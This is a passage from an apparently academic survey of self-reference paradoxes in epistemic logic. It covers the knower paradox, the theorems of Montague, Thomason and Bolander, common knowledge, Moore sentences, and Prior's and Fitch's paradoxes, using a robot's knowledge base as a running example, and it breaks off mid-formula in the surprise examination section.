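Sentences can also be paradoxical without a cycle of reference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) describes Stephen Yablo's infinite list of sentences, each of which means that all the later ones are untrue. If one of them were true, all the later ones would be untrue. But then the next sentence would be true, since all the sentences after it would be untrue, which is a contradiction. So no sentence on the list is true, but that makes the first one true, which is again a contradiction. Every arrow in this graph points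 further down the list, so there is no cycle.

### Fixed points without names

The modal mu-calculus adds fixed points to an operator language and restricts the use of negation. It uses variables such as X, which stand for the set of possible worlds where a sentence would be true, so it doesn't need names for sentences. A formula containing X maps each set of worlds to a set of worlds. For example, KX maps a set to the worlds from which every arrow leads into that set. A fixed point is a set that the formula maps to itself. The operator ν picks out the largest fixed point, and μ picks out the smallest.

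The logic allows νX and μX only if every X in the formula is positive, meaning that it is under an even number of negations, where the first half of an implication counts as one negation. When X is positive, adding worlds to X never removes worlds from the result. If we apply the formula repeatedly, starting with all worlds, the set can only shrink until it reaches the largest fixed point, while starting with no worlds makes it grow until it reaches the smallest. Either process may take infinitely many steps in an infinite model. The formula for "this sentence is true" is X. Every set is a fixed point of this formula, so νX.X is true everywhere and μX.X is true nowhere.

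A knower sentence would be a fixed point of ¬KX, which the rule excludes because X stands under one negation. The earlier model of the robot and the hidden white block shows why the rule is needed. Its world w3 has an arrow only to itself, so KX is true at w3 exactly when X contains w3. It follows that ¬KX is true at w3 exactly when X does not contain w3. No set X can therefore equal the set of worlds where ¬KX is true, so the formula has no fixed point for ν or μ to pick out.

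The rule is stricter than some models require. In provability logic, where arrows never lead back to their starting point, ¬□X does have a fixed point. But the rule guarantees fixed points in every model, and it is enough for common knowledge. A logic can therefore include common knowledge without accepting p ↔ ¬Bp, contrary to what Ahrenbach's second reply suggests.

### Common knowledge

In Hans Christian Andersen's story, everyone in the crowd can see that the Emperor is naked, but no one is sure what the others see. As Bolander observes, the fact becomes common knowledge only when a child says it aloud. From then on everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

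With a knowledge predicate, Bolander expresses this infinite list in one sentence. It quantifies over the codes of all sentences that consist of φ with any number of phrases such as "Bill knows that" in front. The other option is to let the definition refer to itself. If E means "everyone knows that", then φ is common knowledge when everyone knows φ and knows this:

Cφ ↔ E(φ ∧ Cφ)

The infinite list follows from this equivalence. Cφ implies Eφ. Everyone also knows Cφ and can infer Eφ from it, so EEφ holds too. Repeating the argument gives EEEφ, and so on indefinitely.

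In the mu-calculus, common knowledge of φ is νX.E(φ ∧ X), where X occurs positively. For example, suppose a crowd of two, Anna and Ben, and three worlds. The Emperor is naked in u and v and dressed in w. Anna cannot tell u from v, and Ben cannot tell v from w, but each can tell every other pair of worlds apart. The actual world is u, where both know that the Emperor is naked.

1. Start with all three worlds, and keep those where both people know that the Emperor is naked. This removes w, where he is not, and v, where Ben considers w possible. Only u remains.
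2. Keep u only if neither person considers a removed world possible. Anna considers v possible, so u goes too.

No worlds remain, so it is not common knowledge that the Emperor is naked. When the child speaks, the two onlookers can rule out w. Both then know in u and in v that he is naked, so the first step removes neither world and the fact is common knowledge. We need to take the largest fixed point. If we start with the empty set, it stays empty, because no one can know something that is true in no world.

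Gorbow (2023), in *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes*, uses the diagonal lemma to define common knowledge. His system DCB, for "deductively closed belief", is a theory of arithmetic with a belief predicate. Its agents believe whatever follows from their beliefs, and they believe everything that DCB proves. The axiom for the second property refers to DCB itself, so Gorbow uses the lemma to construct that axiom too. For common knowledge, the lemma gives a formula C such that C(u) holds exactly when every member of the group believes both the sentence u and C(u).

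Gorbow proves that C is unique up to equivalence in DCB, meaning that if DCB proves this condition for two formulas C and C′, it also proves that C and C′ are equivalent.

1. Suppose DCB proves that C and C′ are equivalent. Then every agent believes that they are.
2. By closure, an agent believes C(u) exactly when it believes C′(u).
3. The two conditions then require the same beliefs, so C and C′ are in fact equivalent.
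4. DCB can carry out this argument itself. It therefore proves that if the equivalence is provable, it holds. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves this about a sentence also proves the sentence, so DCB proves the equivalence.

Uniqueness depends on DCB itself proving the condition. Gorbow's larger system, KT, adds the principle that whatever agents know is true. For a group that provably has a member, KT also proves the condition for a formula that holds of no sentence, because no member can know something false. This formula corresponds to the empty set in the Emperor example.

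Gorbow also shows that if φ and φ → ψ are common knowledge, so is ψ, and that everything DCB proves is common knowledge. Neither result needs an axiom about common knowledge. He leaves open whether everything KT proves is common knowledge.

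## The knower paradox and the theorems of Montague and Thomason

For any theory with a knowledge predicate K and a little arithmetic, the diagonal lemma gives a knower sentence β that is equivalent to ¬Kβ. The knower paradox is that if the theory also contains ordinary principles about knowledge, we can prove both that the agent knows β and that it does not.

Bolander tells it about a man called Mr X. Let S be the sentence "Mr X does not know S."

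1. Suppose Mr X knows S. Whatever anyone knows is true, so S is true. But then Mr X does not know S, which contradicts the supposition. So Mr X does not know S.
2. This conclusion is S itself, so we have proved S.
3. Nothing in the argument is beyond Mr X. If he goes through it, he also proves S, and so comes to know it. But step 1 showed that he does not know it.

The first two steps are strange but consistent. They show that Mr X can express a truth that he can never know, although his neighbour Mr Y can know it. The contradiction arises only when Mr X follows the proof himself. In the liar paradox, by contrast, "this sentence is not true" leads to a contradiction even if nobody reasons about it.

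### The derivation

In symbols, the argument runs as follows.

1. β ↔ ¬Kβ. This is the diagonal lemma.
2. Kβ → β, by factivity.
3. ¬Kβ. If Kβ were true, line 2 would give β, and line 1 would then give ¬Kβ.
4. K(β ↔ ¬Kβ). The agent knows the theorems of arithmetic, and line 1 is one of them.
5. K(Kβ → β). The agent knows that factivity holds for β.
6. K¬Kβ, from 4 and 5 by closure.
7. Kβ, from 4 and 6 by closure.
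8. Kβ ∧ ¬Kβ, from 3 and 7.

Lines 4 to 6 repeat lines 1 to 3 inside the agent's knowledge. We reason about the agent and conclude ¬Kβ, and then the agent reasons about itself and reaches the same conclusion.

Line 4 requires less than necessitation does. The agent has to know whatever Robinson's arithmetic Q proves, including the theorems of logic, but it doesn't have to know the theory's further principles about K, so line 5 needs its own premise.

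### Four sets of principles that contradict themselves

Bolander proves four theorems of this kind. Each column of the table lists principles that are inconsistent with Q when K is a predicate and the principles apply to every sentence. In Thomason's theorem and Bolander's own, K stands for belief.

| Principle | Formula | Tarski | Montague | Thomason | Bolander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete knowledge | φ → Kφ | yes | | | |
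| Factivity | Kφ → φ | yes | yes | | |
| Acceptance of one's own soundness schema | K(Kφ → φ) | | yes | yes | |
| Known arithmetic | Kφ, for every theorem φ of Q | | yes | yes | yes |
| Closure | K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ) | | yes | yes | yes |
| Consistency | ¬(Kφ ∧ K¬φ) | | | yes | yes |
| Positive introspection | Kφ → KKφ | | | yes | yes |
| Negative introspection | ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ | | | | yes |

Alfred Tarski's theorem was originally about truth, but it also applies to knowledge. If a theory contains Kφ ↔ φ for every sentence φ, then it proves Kβ ↔ β. Since β is also equivalent to ¬Kβ, the theory proves the contradiction Kβ ↔ ¬Kβ. Therefore, no agent can know all the truths its language can express and nothing false. Bolander remarks that this did not much trouble researchers in artificial intelligence, because nobody expected to build an agent that knew everything.

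Montague's theorem worried them more. Its four principles are the ones used in the eight-line derivation, and each seems a modest requirement for a knowledgeable agent. *Languages with Self-Reference II* (Perlis 1988) gives a quick proof of an even shorter version, which uses only factivity and full necessitation. Factivity gives ¬Kβ, as in line 3, and this is equivalent to β. The theory therefore proves β, so necessitation gives Kβ, which contradicts ¬Kβ.

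The problem also arises for belief. Beliefs can be false, so factivity no longer applies, but lines 4 to 7 of the derivation never use it. With B in place of K, they still give B¬Bβ and Bβ, so the agent believes β and also believes that it does not believe β. Positive introspection then adds BBβ. The agent therefore believes both Bβ and ¬Bβ, which violates the consistency principle. This is Thomason's theorem in Bolander's form. Thomason did not assume consistency and concluded that the agent believes every sentence. In that version the agent's beliefs contradict each other, but a theory that describes the agent from outside can remain consistent.

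Bolander's own theorem also drops the assumption that the agent accepts its soundness schema. None of the remaining principles connects belief with truth, and the proof uses a different argument.

1. Suppose Bβ. The agent believes β → ¬Bβ, so by closure it believes ¬Bβ.
2. By positive introspection, it also believes Bβ. Consistency rules this out, so the supposition was wrong and ¬Bβ holds.
3. By negative introspection, B¬Bβ.
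4. The agent believes ¬Bβ → β, so by closure Bβ, which contradicts step 2.

There is still a link with truth, because negative introspection and closure commit the agent to its soundness schema, as they do in the operator system KD45. Bolander's premises therefore imply all of Thomason's, and Bolander's theorem follows from Thomason's. The theorem is important because a designer might choose Bolander's premises without noticing that they imply the soundness schema.

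S5, the standard system for knowledge, contains Montague's premises, and KD45, the standard system for belief, contains Bolander's. Both systems become inconsistent if we turn the operator into a predicate and add Q, leaving everything else unchanged.

### The original sentence of 1960

David Kaplan and Montague first published the paradox in 1960, in a paper about the surprise examination. Their sentence D means "the agent knows that this sentence is false":

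D ↔ K(¬D)

De Vos, Verbrugge and Kooi (2023), in *Solutions to the Knower Paradox in the Light of Haack’s Criteria*, set out the three premises of the original argument:

- E1: K(¬D) → ¬D.
- E2: K(E1).
- E3: if ¬D follows from E1, and the agent knows E1, then the agent knows ¬D.

If D is true, then K(¬D) is true, and E1 gives ¬D. So D is false. This argument used only E1 and the theory of syntax, so ¬D follows from E1. By E2 and E3, the agent knows ¬D, so D is also true.

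In 1963, Montague used a sentence like β, equivalent to "the agent does not know this sentence". Negating both sides of the equivalence for D gives ¬D ↔ ¬K(¬D), so ¬D is a sentence of the same kind. The premises differ more. The 1960 argument needs only three claims about particular sentences, so it applies even to an agent that knows little else and reasons badly about most subjects. The 1963 theorem uses general principles, so it applies to any theory of knowledge that contains them.

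### A harmless-looking record

A designer could exclude β as a sentence that no robot would ever need. But a robot can also contradict itself with a sentence it has good reason to record, such as "I know no sentence about the striped block". Let φ be this sentence:

∀x(About(x, striped) → ¬Kx)

If every sentence that contains the block's name counts as being about the block, then so does φ, and a robot that records Kφ contradicts itself, as shown earlier. The argument requires only factivity and enough arithmetic to verify that φ contains the name "striped". It doesn't require closure or any form of introspection.

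If the robot merely believes φ, the theory can treat the belief as false without contradiction. But a robot that believes arithmetic and whatever follows from its beliefs will also believe ¬Bφ. With positive introspection it believes Bφ too, so its beliefs are inconsistent.

Ordinary remarks can have the same structure. Bolander's example is "I know only two things about Malaysia", which looks like a third thing the speaker knows. Perlis imagines an agent with exactly two beliefs. If it comes to believe that it has only two, it then has three, so the new belief is false. A new belief that it has at least two would be true. Perlis concludes that an agent can change its beliefs by forming a belief about all of them, and that a theory which ignores time hides the change.

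These cases are easier to fix than β, because the robot can date its record or its designer can define "about" more narrowly. But β is present in every theory that contains Q, whatever the robot has recorded.

### Knowing one's own truthfulness

The principles cannot all be true, so we must reject at least one of them or restrict the language or the logic. De Vos and colleagues follow the philosopher Susan Haack in requiring an objection to the rejected principle that does not depend on the paradox. Without such an objection, rejecting the principle avoids the contradiction but does not explain it.

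Almost nobody wants to give up the factivity of knowledge, Kφ → φ. The principle that the agent knows its knowledge is factive, K(Kφ → φ), is more controversial. Gabriel Uzquiano argued in 2004 that a little reflection on the relevant instance "should convince any sophisticated epistemic subject that it is true". Recognizing its truth seems to require only an understanding of the word "know".

Jerzak (2017), in *Non-Classical Knowledge*, objects that the formula expressing factivity in the derivation is not such a simple truth. A theory of arithmetic refers to sentences by number, so an instance of factivity might be K(587) → ∃x(x = 0), which means that if the agent knows sentence number 587, then something equals zero. To see that this is an instance of factivity, one has to know that 587 is the code of "something equals zero". Similarly, someone can fully understand knowledge and still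 not know that if he knows the first sentence John uttered yesterday, then Mary came to the party, because he may not know that John's sentence was "Mary came to the party".

The objection makes Uzquiano's claim doubtful for people who have never worked through a coding system. The objection is weaker for an ideal reasoner, since anyone patient enough can compute the codes. A robot may not need to compute them, because its designer can include the instances in its axioms.

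Jerzak also shows that the paradox can arise without any coding. He prints a star next to the sentence "You don't know the first starred sentence on the page you're reading," and a reader can see which sentence this is about. We can know that a sentence is true without knowing what it tells us, for instance when a physicist we trust uses words we don't understand. Jerzak argues that the reader can't escape the paradox by knowing in this way that the starred sentence is true, because the reader understands every word of it.

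If an agent's knowledge is what a program can prove, there is a separate reason to doubt the premise. When φ is 0 = 1, the premise gives K(K(0 = 1) → 0 = 1). Since the agent knows that 0 = 1 is false, it can infer that it does not know 0 = 1, and so that its knowledge is consistent. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent theory of this strength, with axioms that a computer can list, proves its own consistency. As Jerzak points out, this does not refute the premise outright, because the agent may not know that its knowledge includes everything the program proves. Jerzak's point does not apply to an agent that has correctly identified its own program.

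*Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (Alexander and Pedersen, 2023) shows that dropping this premise can be enough to avoid the contradiction. The paper treats knowledge as an operator K and adds the axiom p ↔ K¬p, a version of the 1960 sentence. In its model, p is false and the agent knows exactly what follows from logic, closure, this equivalence and the fact that it knows these things. Everything the agent knows is true, but it does not know this about itself in every case. Adding positive introspection does not introduce an inconsistency.

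The agent can fail to know an instance Kφ → φ of the schema only when it does not know φ. If it knows φ, it can infer the instance, which is weaker than φ.

For belief, the premise is doubtful even without the paradox. In *No Future*, Horsten and Leitgeb (2001) find it unclear how one could argue that, for every sentence, it is rational to believe that the sentence is true if it is rational to believe it. Anyone who has discovered past mistakes has some reason to expect more. But a designer who rejects the premise must also reject negative introspection or one of the other principles that together imply it.

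### Closure

Stephen Maitzen argued in 1998 that the paradox is a reason to abandon closure. If knowing something does not guarantee knowing its consequences, the agent can have the knowledge in lines 4 and 5 without knowing β.

Jerzak points out that the paradox needs closure only from a single premise. Kβ → β implies β with the help of arithmetic and logic, so the agent does not have to combine several uncertain pieces of knowledge. This avoids the usual argument against closure, which is that small risks of error add up. For example, an author may know each of the thousand statements in her book without knowing that the whole book is free of mistakes. A person may still fail to notice the proof of β from Kβ → β, but it is short.

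*The Paradox of the Knower without Epistemic Closure* (Cross, 2001) replies to arguments like Maitzen's with a version of the paradox that does not use closure. Let K\*φ mean that the agent knows some sentence from which φ follows by arithmetic and logic. By definition, if K\*φ holds and ψ follows from φ in the same way, then K\*ψ holds too, even if the agent does not know ψ. Let δ be a sentence equivalent to ¬K\*δ.

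1. What follows from a truth is true, so K\*δ → δ.
2. This implies ¬K\*δ, just as factivity implied ¬Kβ, and therefore δ.
3. Suppose the agent knows the conditional in step 1. Then it knows a sentence from which δ follows. So K\*δ, which contradicts step 2.

The agent itself never has to draw the conclusion. Cross saw this as a reason to keep closure and question the agent's knowledge of factivity instead. Uzquiano replied that closure might still be the source of the paradox. An opponent of closure can ask how the agent comes to know the conditional in step 1, if not by inferring it from other things it knows.

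According to *The Paradox of the Knower revisited*, the dispute depends on whether knowledge is understood as "thin", meaning separate from evidence and justification, or "thick", meaning similar to mathematical provability. The thick notion is the relevant one for an agent whose knowledge consists of the theorems of its knowledge base. Closure is then hard to deny, since theorems are closed under inference. But Gödel's theorem also applies to the thick notion, which counts against the agent knowing that its own knowledge is factive.

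Gorbow gives another reason why rejecting closure is not enough. Even if real knowledge is not closed under logical consequence, we can talk about everything that follows from it, and we need a consistent theory of that too.

### Necessitation

Montague's short version proves β and concludes by necessitation that the agent knows β. Parent (2016) reports in *A new modal liar* that Dean has challenged this step. The proof of β depends on factivity, a principle about the agent's own knowledge, and applying the rule assumes that the agent knows whatever follows from factivity. Alexander and Pedersen make this assumption explicit. If a theory contains Kφ → φ, applying the rule once gives K(Kφ → φ), so the theory can include the most disputed premise without listing it.

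Gorbow defends the rule as an idealization in which the agent knows the axioms and can gain knowledge by deduction from them. Accepting the rule does not require believing that actual people know every theorem, but he considers it unacceptable for such a natural rule to contradict other well-motivated principles.

Parent tries to derive a paradox without it. He uses an operator for necessity, but the argument also works with K. Suppose that K(q ↔ ¬Kq) holds at some world, and that factivity holds at every world.

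1. By factivity, the equivalence q ↔ ¬Kq is true at this world. If q were false there, Kq would be true, and then q would be true. So q is true.
2. By the equivalence, Kq is false. There must then be a world that the agent considers possible where q is false.
3. The agent knows the equivalence, so it is true at that second world as well. Since q is false there, Kq is true there, and by factivity so is q. This is a contradiction.

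Parent never applies the rule of necessitation, but step 3 uses factivity at a world that the agent merely considers possible. Knowledge is truth at all such worlds, so if factivity holds at all of them, the agent knows factivity. Alexander and Pedersen point out more generally that necessitation always holds in possible-worlds models. Parent's argument therefore still relies on the assumption that made the rule controversial.

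Bolander's versions of the theorems of Montague and Thomason are more useful for testing the objection to necessitation. They assume only that the agent knows arithmetic and logic and, as a separate assumption, that it accepts its own soundness schema. Anyone who raises the objection has to say which of these the agent lacks.

### Negative introspection

Giving up negative introspection blocks Bolander's proof, and there is a good reason to give it up that does not depend on β. Suppose a computer can list all the agent's beliefs, as it can if the agent derives them from a fixed set of axioms. If the agent had perfect introspection, we could find out whether it believed φ by waiting for either Bφ or ¬Bφ to appear on the list. One of them would have to appear, and if the agent's beliefs were consistent, it would be the right one. But no procedure can decide, for every sentence, whether it belongs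 to a consistent theory that contains Q. So if the agent's beliefs form such a theory, it cannot have perfect introspection about every sentence of its language.

A robot that believes only the sentences stored in its database can still check which sentences are missing. But Bolander's theorem also requires beliefs to be closed under logical consequence. The stored sentences are not, so the theorem does not apply to this robot.

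Without negative introspection, an agent may still accept its soundness schema for some other reason. If it does, Thomason's theorem applies to it.

### Past and future

Horsten and Leitgeb show that predicates for time can lead to similar trouble. Their predicates are G ("at every future time"), H ("at every past time"), F ("at some future time") and P ("at some past time"). The theory contains Q and closure for G and H, together with these principles:

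- φ → HFφ. If something is true now, then at every past time it was going to be true at some later time. A mirror-image principle, φ → GPφ, covers the future.
- Gφ ↔ ¬F¬φ, and likewise Hφ ↔ ¬P¬φ.
- If the theory proves φ, it also proves Gφ and Hφ.

None of this resembles factivity, since something can be true at every future time without being true now. The diagonal lemma provides a sentence α equivalent to HF¬α, which can be read as "At every past time, this sentence was going to be false at some later time."

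1. Suppose α is false. By the first principle, HF¬α. But this is equivalent to α. So α is true, and HF¬α holds.
2. The theory has now proved α, so it proves Gα. This means that α will never be false: ¬F¬α.
3. Since this is also a theorem, H¬F¬α.
4. At every past time, then, both F¬α and ¬F¬α were true. This is impossible, so there were no past times.

The mirror image of α shows that there are no future times either, hence the title *No Future*. The theory is still consistent, because it holds in a world that lasts for a single moment. Adding that time has no first moment (Hφ → Pφ) leads to a contradiction, even without closure.

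The first argument needs principles for both the past and the future. Horsten and Leitgeb note that the principles for the past are consistent on their own, even if time has no first moment. But they become inconsistent when Hφ → HHφ is added. This formula means that if φ was true at every past time, then at every past time it had always been true, which is plausible if any time before a past time is itself past.

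Philosophers who blame the knower paradox on a mistaken view of knowledge need a different explanation for the result in *No Future*. An agent may well overestimate how much it knows about itself, but the principles behind that result do not mention an agent.

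## Paradoxes in languages that treat belief as an operator

Montague's theorem concerns predicates, and S5 and KD45 are consistent when K and B are operators. However, the consistency proofs cover only languages that cannot describe their own formulas or quantify over what the agent believes. Even these languages contain truths that an agent cannot believe, and some natural additions to them bring the contradictions back.

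### Truths that an agent cannot believe

Suppose the striped block is on the white one, but the robot does not believe that it is. If p stands for "the striped block is on the white one", the following sentence is true:

p ∧ ¬Bp

Philosophers call "p, but I do not believe that p" a Moore sentence, after G.E. Moore. It would be absurd to assert, and a robot with consistent beliefs and positive introspection cannot believe it.

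1. Suppose B(p ∧ ¬Bp).
2. By closure, Bp and B¬Bp.
3. By positive introspection, Bp gives BBp.
4. The robot therefore believes both Bp and ¬Bp, which consistency rules out.

The sentence is ultimately built from a claim about two blocks, so it does not refer to itself. The derivation shows only that the robot will fail to believe a truth that its user can believe, which doesn't make the theory inconsistent.

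*The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Yamada, 2026) examines which principles the argument needs. In a model with two worlds, each world has a single belief arrow, which leads to the other, and p is true only in the second. In the first world, the robot considers only the second possible. In the second world, p is true but the robot does not believe it, because the arrow from that world leads back to the first, where p is false. So in the first world the robot consistently believes p ∧ ¬Bp. The robot lacks positive introspection, and adding negative introspection alone would not prevent such a belief.

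But the belief is false, because p is false in the first world. If we treat knowledge as true belief, as Yamada does, nobody can know a Moore sentence about themselves, even without introspection, because the sentence is true only if ¬Bp holds and believing it requires Bp.

In KD45 and S5, Yamada proves that three descriptions of a formula φ coincide:

- the agent can never believe φ;
- the agent can never know φ;
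- φ is equivalent to φ ∧ ¬Bφ.

The second and third are equivalent because both mean that φ implies ¬Bφ. To connect them with the first, suppose the agent believes φ. Then φ is true in every world it considers possible. By introspection, it has the same beliefs in those worlds as in the actual one, so it also believes φ there and therefore knows φ there. So if an agent can believe a formula, it can also know it.

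The third description resembles the knower sentence, β ↔ ¬Bβ, but is weaker. A Moore sentence is false whenever the agent believes it, but it can also be false when the agent does not. The knower sentence must be true if the agent does not believe it, and the paradox depends on this.

An agent can believe some disjunctions of Moore sentences. If the robot is sure that p or q is true but not sure which, it can believe (p ∧ ¬Bp) ∨ (q ∧ ¬Bq), which means that at least one of p and q is true without the robot believing it. New cases also arise when a sentence concerns another agent's beliefs. For example, Sue cannot believe "Bill believes p, and Sue does not believe that he does", but Bill can.

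### Announcements that refute themselves

In the earlier three-world example, the robot cannot tell the actual world w1, where the white block is on the floor, from w2, where it is not. Its user now says, "The white block is on the floor, and you do not know it." This is true in w1 and false in w2, so a robot that trusts its user rules out w2. It then knows that the block is on the floor, which makes the user's sentence false. The robot has still learned that the sentence was true before the user said it.

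An announcement is self-refuting if it always becomes false in this way, and eventually self-refuting if repeating it often enough makes it false. In S5, the eventually self-refuting formulas are exactly those the agent cannot know, a result Yamada takes from Holliday and Icard. The reason is easiest to see with finitely many worlds. If the agent cannot know φ, then whenever φ is true, the agent considers some world possible where φ is false. Each true announcement of φ therefore removes at least one world, and since there are finitely many, φ eventually becomes false. But if the agent can know φ, then in some situation φ holds in every world the agent considers possible, and repeating φ changes nothing.

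Moore sentences also defeat the principle that every truth can be known. In 1963, Frederic Fitch published an argument showing that this principle implies that every truth is already known. The argument runs as follows, with ◇ meaning "it is possible that".

1. Suppose that p → ◇Kp holds for every p.
2. Putting p ∧ ¬Kp in place of p, we get: if p ∧ ¬Kp is true, someone could know it.
3. Nobody could know it, so it is not true.
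4. Since this holds for every p, every truth is known.

Fan (2026), in *Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes*, rejects step 2. He takes "every p" to cover only propositions that an agent can hold as stable candidates for knowledge. He holds that we can understand p ∧ ¬Kp but cannot coherently treat it as something we might come to know. Fan gives a three-world model in which every truth of the permitted kind can be known and some truths are not known. The restriction blocks the argument by excluding p ∧ ¬Kp from the principle, though p ∧ ¬Kp is still true and unknowable in the model.

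### Substitution as an operator

Perlis (1986) argued in *Self-Reference, Knowledge, Belief, and Modality* that operators are "on no firmer ground" than predicates once both can refer to their own sentences. Two theorems in his longer 1988 paper support the claim.

The simpler one, his Theorem 5.3, adds an operator Sub that takes three formulas. Sub(φ, ψ, χ) is equivalent to the formula we get from φ by replacing every occurrence of χ except the last with ψ. For example, Sub(p ∨ p, q, p) is equivalent to q ∨ p. Perlis proves that any modal logic with such an operator is inconsistent. Let N be the formula ¬Sub(p, p, p).

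1. Consider the formula Sub(N, N, p).
2. To find out what it is equivalent to, we take N and replace every p except the last with N. Since N contains p three times, the result is ¬Sub(N, N, p).
3. So Sub(N, N, p) is equivalent to its own negation.

The rule about the last occurrence keeps the third p in place, so the result has the same form as the original formula. The proof uses no names for formulas and no variables.

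The paradox also uses no principle about knowledge or belief, so it is a version of the liar paradox. A defender of operators can object that Sub is an operator only in its grammar. K treats formulas alike if they are true in the same worlds, but Sub depends on how they are written. For example, p ∨ p and p are equivalent, but Sub(p ∨ p, q, p) gives q ∨ p, while Sub(p, q, p) gives p, because Sub leaves the last occurrence of p in place and p has only one.

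Theorem 5.1 is harder to dismiss. In it, K remains an ordinary operator, but the language also has names for its formulas, a function for substitution and a predicate True. The rules for True are deliberately weak. They allow us to pass between True(⌜φ⌝) and φ except where φ directly negates True, and without K they are consistent. Perlis uses substitution to construct a sentence ρ:

1. ρ ↔ ¬K True(⌜ρ⌝).
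2. True(⌜ρ⌝) ↔ ρ. The rules permit this because the negation in ρ stands in front of K, not in front of True.
3. K True(⌜ρ⌝) ↔ Kρ, from 2 by necessitation and closure.
4. ρ ↔ ¬Kρ, from 1 and 3.

Line 4 is a knower sentence, so the usual contradiction follows by factivity and necessitation. The theorem holds because K True(x) is a well-formed formula in which x ranges over sentences. An operator combined with a truth predicate can therefore express what a knowledge predicate expresses, and it leads to the same paradox.

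S5 contains neither Sub nor True, so its consistency is not in doubt. Perlis agrees, but he thinks that an agent with common sense needs to reason about substitutions. For example, we tell people that we would have understood them if they had said "John" instead of "Mr. Smith". We also follow general rules, such as using a plural verb with a plural subject. A machine that could not reason about substitutions would not understand us if we asked why it had said "Mr. Smith" instead of "John".

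These examples show that an agent should be able to describe the result of a substitution, but not that it must also be able to assert the result. Perlis himself separates the two abilities. A function that produces the name of the altered sentence does not cause a paradox on its own. Paradoxes can arise when the agent can also call the altered sentence true, as it would in "If you had said 'John', you would have been right". That remark is ordinary too, so Perlis's argument still has force, but it supports a truth predicate more than it supports substitution.

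Ghari (2014), in *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics*, describes a more direct way to lose consistency. For each formula in which p occurs only inside a modal operator, we add a new formula that is its fixed point. One of these new formulas is equivalent to "I do not know this". Any modal logic with factivity then becomes inconsistent, and so does any logic of belief with consistency and positive introspection. Negative introspection is unnecessary because the agent knows everything the logic proves, not just arithmetic. In the belief case, let β be the added formula equivalent to ¬Bβ. The logic proves ¬Bβ by the argument we used for Moore sentences. It therefore proves β, and necessitation gives Bβ, which is a contradiction. A logic with positive introspection but neither factivity nor consistency of belief remains consistent when the fixed points are added.

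### "Everything I conclude at noon is false"

Variables that take the place of formulas let an operator language express "Bill knows everything Sue knows". Arthur Prior discovered a strange consequence of such variables, which he published in *On a family of paradoxes* (1960). Let Qp mean "the robot concludes at noon that p", and let λ be the sentence

∀p(Qp → ¬p),

or "everything the robot concludes at noon is false". Suppose the robot concludes λ at noon.

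1. If λ is true, it applies to λ itself: Qλ → ¬λ. Since Qλ holds, λ is false. So λ is false in any case.
2. The robot has therefore concluded something false at noon, namely λ.
3. Since λ is false, not everything the robot concludes at noon is false. So it has also concluded something true.
4. Nothing is both true and false, so the robot has concluded at least two things at noon.

This is a theorem, not a contradiction, but it is odd because it seems to predict what is in the robot's log. We can apparently build a robot that writes down only λ at noon, yet the theorem rules this out by logic alone. The theorem assumes nothing about Q, so Q can also mean "the robot writes at noon that" or "the robot seems to write at noon that".

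The result is unsurprising if the robot concludes everything that follows from its conclusions, because it will also have concluded that snow is white or not white. But Bacon, Hawthorne and Uzquiano (2016), in *Higher-Order Free Logic and the Prior-Kaplan Paradox*, point out that this explanation does not apply to writing, using the example of a man who writes a single sentence on a whiteboard at midnight. Williamson, in *Reply to Bacon, Hawthorne, and Uzquiano*, reports writing such a sentence himself at 8.45 one morning, and admits that Prior's theorem "just looks to be false" of what happened.

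Prior answered that the sentence on the board expresses nothing, so its author did not write that everything he wrote was false. Bacon and colleagues object that the theorem also applies to what someone seems to write, where the same answer would require denying that he even *seems* to have written it. Other philosophers hold that he wrote two things, or something other than what he appeared to write. They then have to explain what the extra or different proposition is.

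We can also block the proof by restricting the step from a general claim to its instances, which line 1 uses to apply λ to itself. Bertrand Russell's division of propositions into levels has this effect, because a claim about all propositions of one level belongs to the next level up and so is not among the propositions it is about. Another option is to restrict the instances without adding levels. The robot may then have concluded that everything it concludes at noon is false, although there is nothing that it concluded. Bacon and colleagues compare this with empty names. Alice can say that Pegasus flies without there being anything that she said flies. Fan's restriction would also block Prior's proof, because it does not allow a quantified sentence such as λ as an instance.

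The restriction makes it harder for an agent to reason about what others know. From "Bill knows everything Sue knows" and "Sue knows that the concert is sold out", we could infer that Bill knows it too only if we added the premise that "the concert is sold out" expresses a proposition within the quantifier's range. Williamson objects that explanations in natural science would also need such premises at every step, even when they have nothing to do with anyone's thoughts. According to Bacon and colleagues, results like Prior's return if we add plausible principles about which propositions there are.

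In the end, they write, "our own inclination is to take Prior's results at face value". Williamson agrees. He would keep the logic simple and attribute the complications to verbs such as "write", which may stand for several slightly different relations. He also thinks that what someone has written or thought can depend on facts that are far from obvious, even to that person. He concedes that none of this yet explains what happened at 8.45. For a designer, though, accepting the theorem has a clear advantage, because it only requires accepting one surprising fact about an odd sentence and leaves all other reasoning with quantifiers unchanged.

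David Kaplan found a related problem in the idea that propositions are sets of possible worlds. It seems coherent to suppose that, for every proposition, there is a possible world in which someone is thinking only that proposition. Each proposition would then need a world of its own. But there are always more sets of worlds than worlds, even when there are infinitely many worlds. The robot's original model had three worlds and therefore eight propositions, so at least five of them could not be anyone's only thought in any world.

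Kaplan objected to a theory of meaning on which logic alone refutes the supposition, though he did not insist that the supposition was true. David Lewis and others replied that it is false because there are too few worlds. Bacon and colleagues note that this reply does not resolve Prior's puzzle, which involves only one proposition, for which one world would be enough.

### The surprise examination

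A teacher announces that there will be an exam next week and that it will be a surprise. The students reason that it cannot be on the last day, because if it had not happened by the evening before, they would know it was coming. They then rule out the day before that in the same way, and so on back to the start of the week. They conclude that there can be no surprise exam. The teacher gives the exam on Wednesday, and it surprises them.

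Chow (1998), in *The Surprise Examination or Unexpected Hanging Paradox*, counts nearly a hundred papers on the puzzle but finds no agreed solution. In the simplest case, there is only one possible day, and the teacher says, "There will be an exam tomorrow, but you do not know that." This Moore sentence may well be true, but the students cannot know it, however reliable the teacher is.

With two days, the students also have to reason about what they will know later. Let E₁ and E₂ mean that the exam is on the first or the second day, and let K₁ and K₂ stand for what the students know on the evening before each. The announcement, A, is

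(E₁ → ¬K₁E₁) ∧ (E₂ → (¬K₂E₂ ∧ K₂¬E₁)) ∧ (E₁ ∨ E₂).

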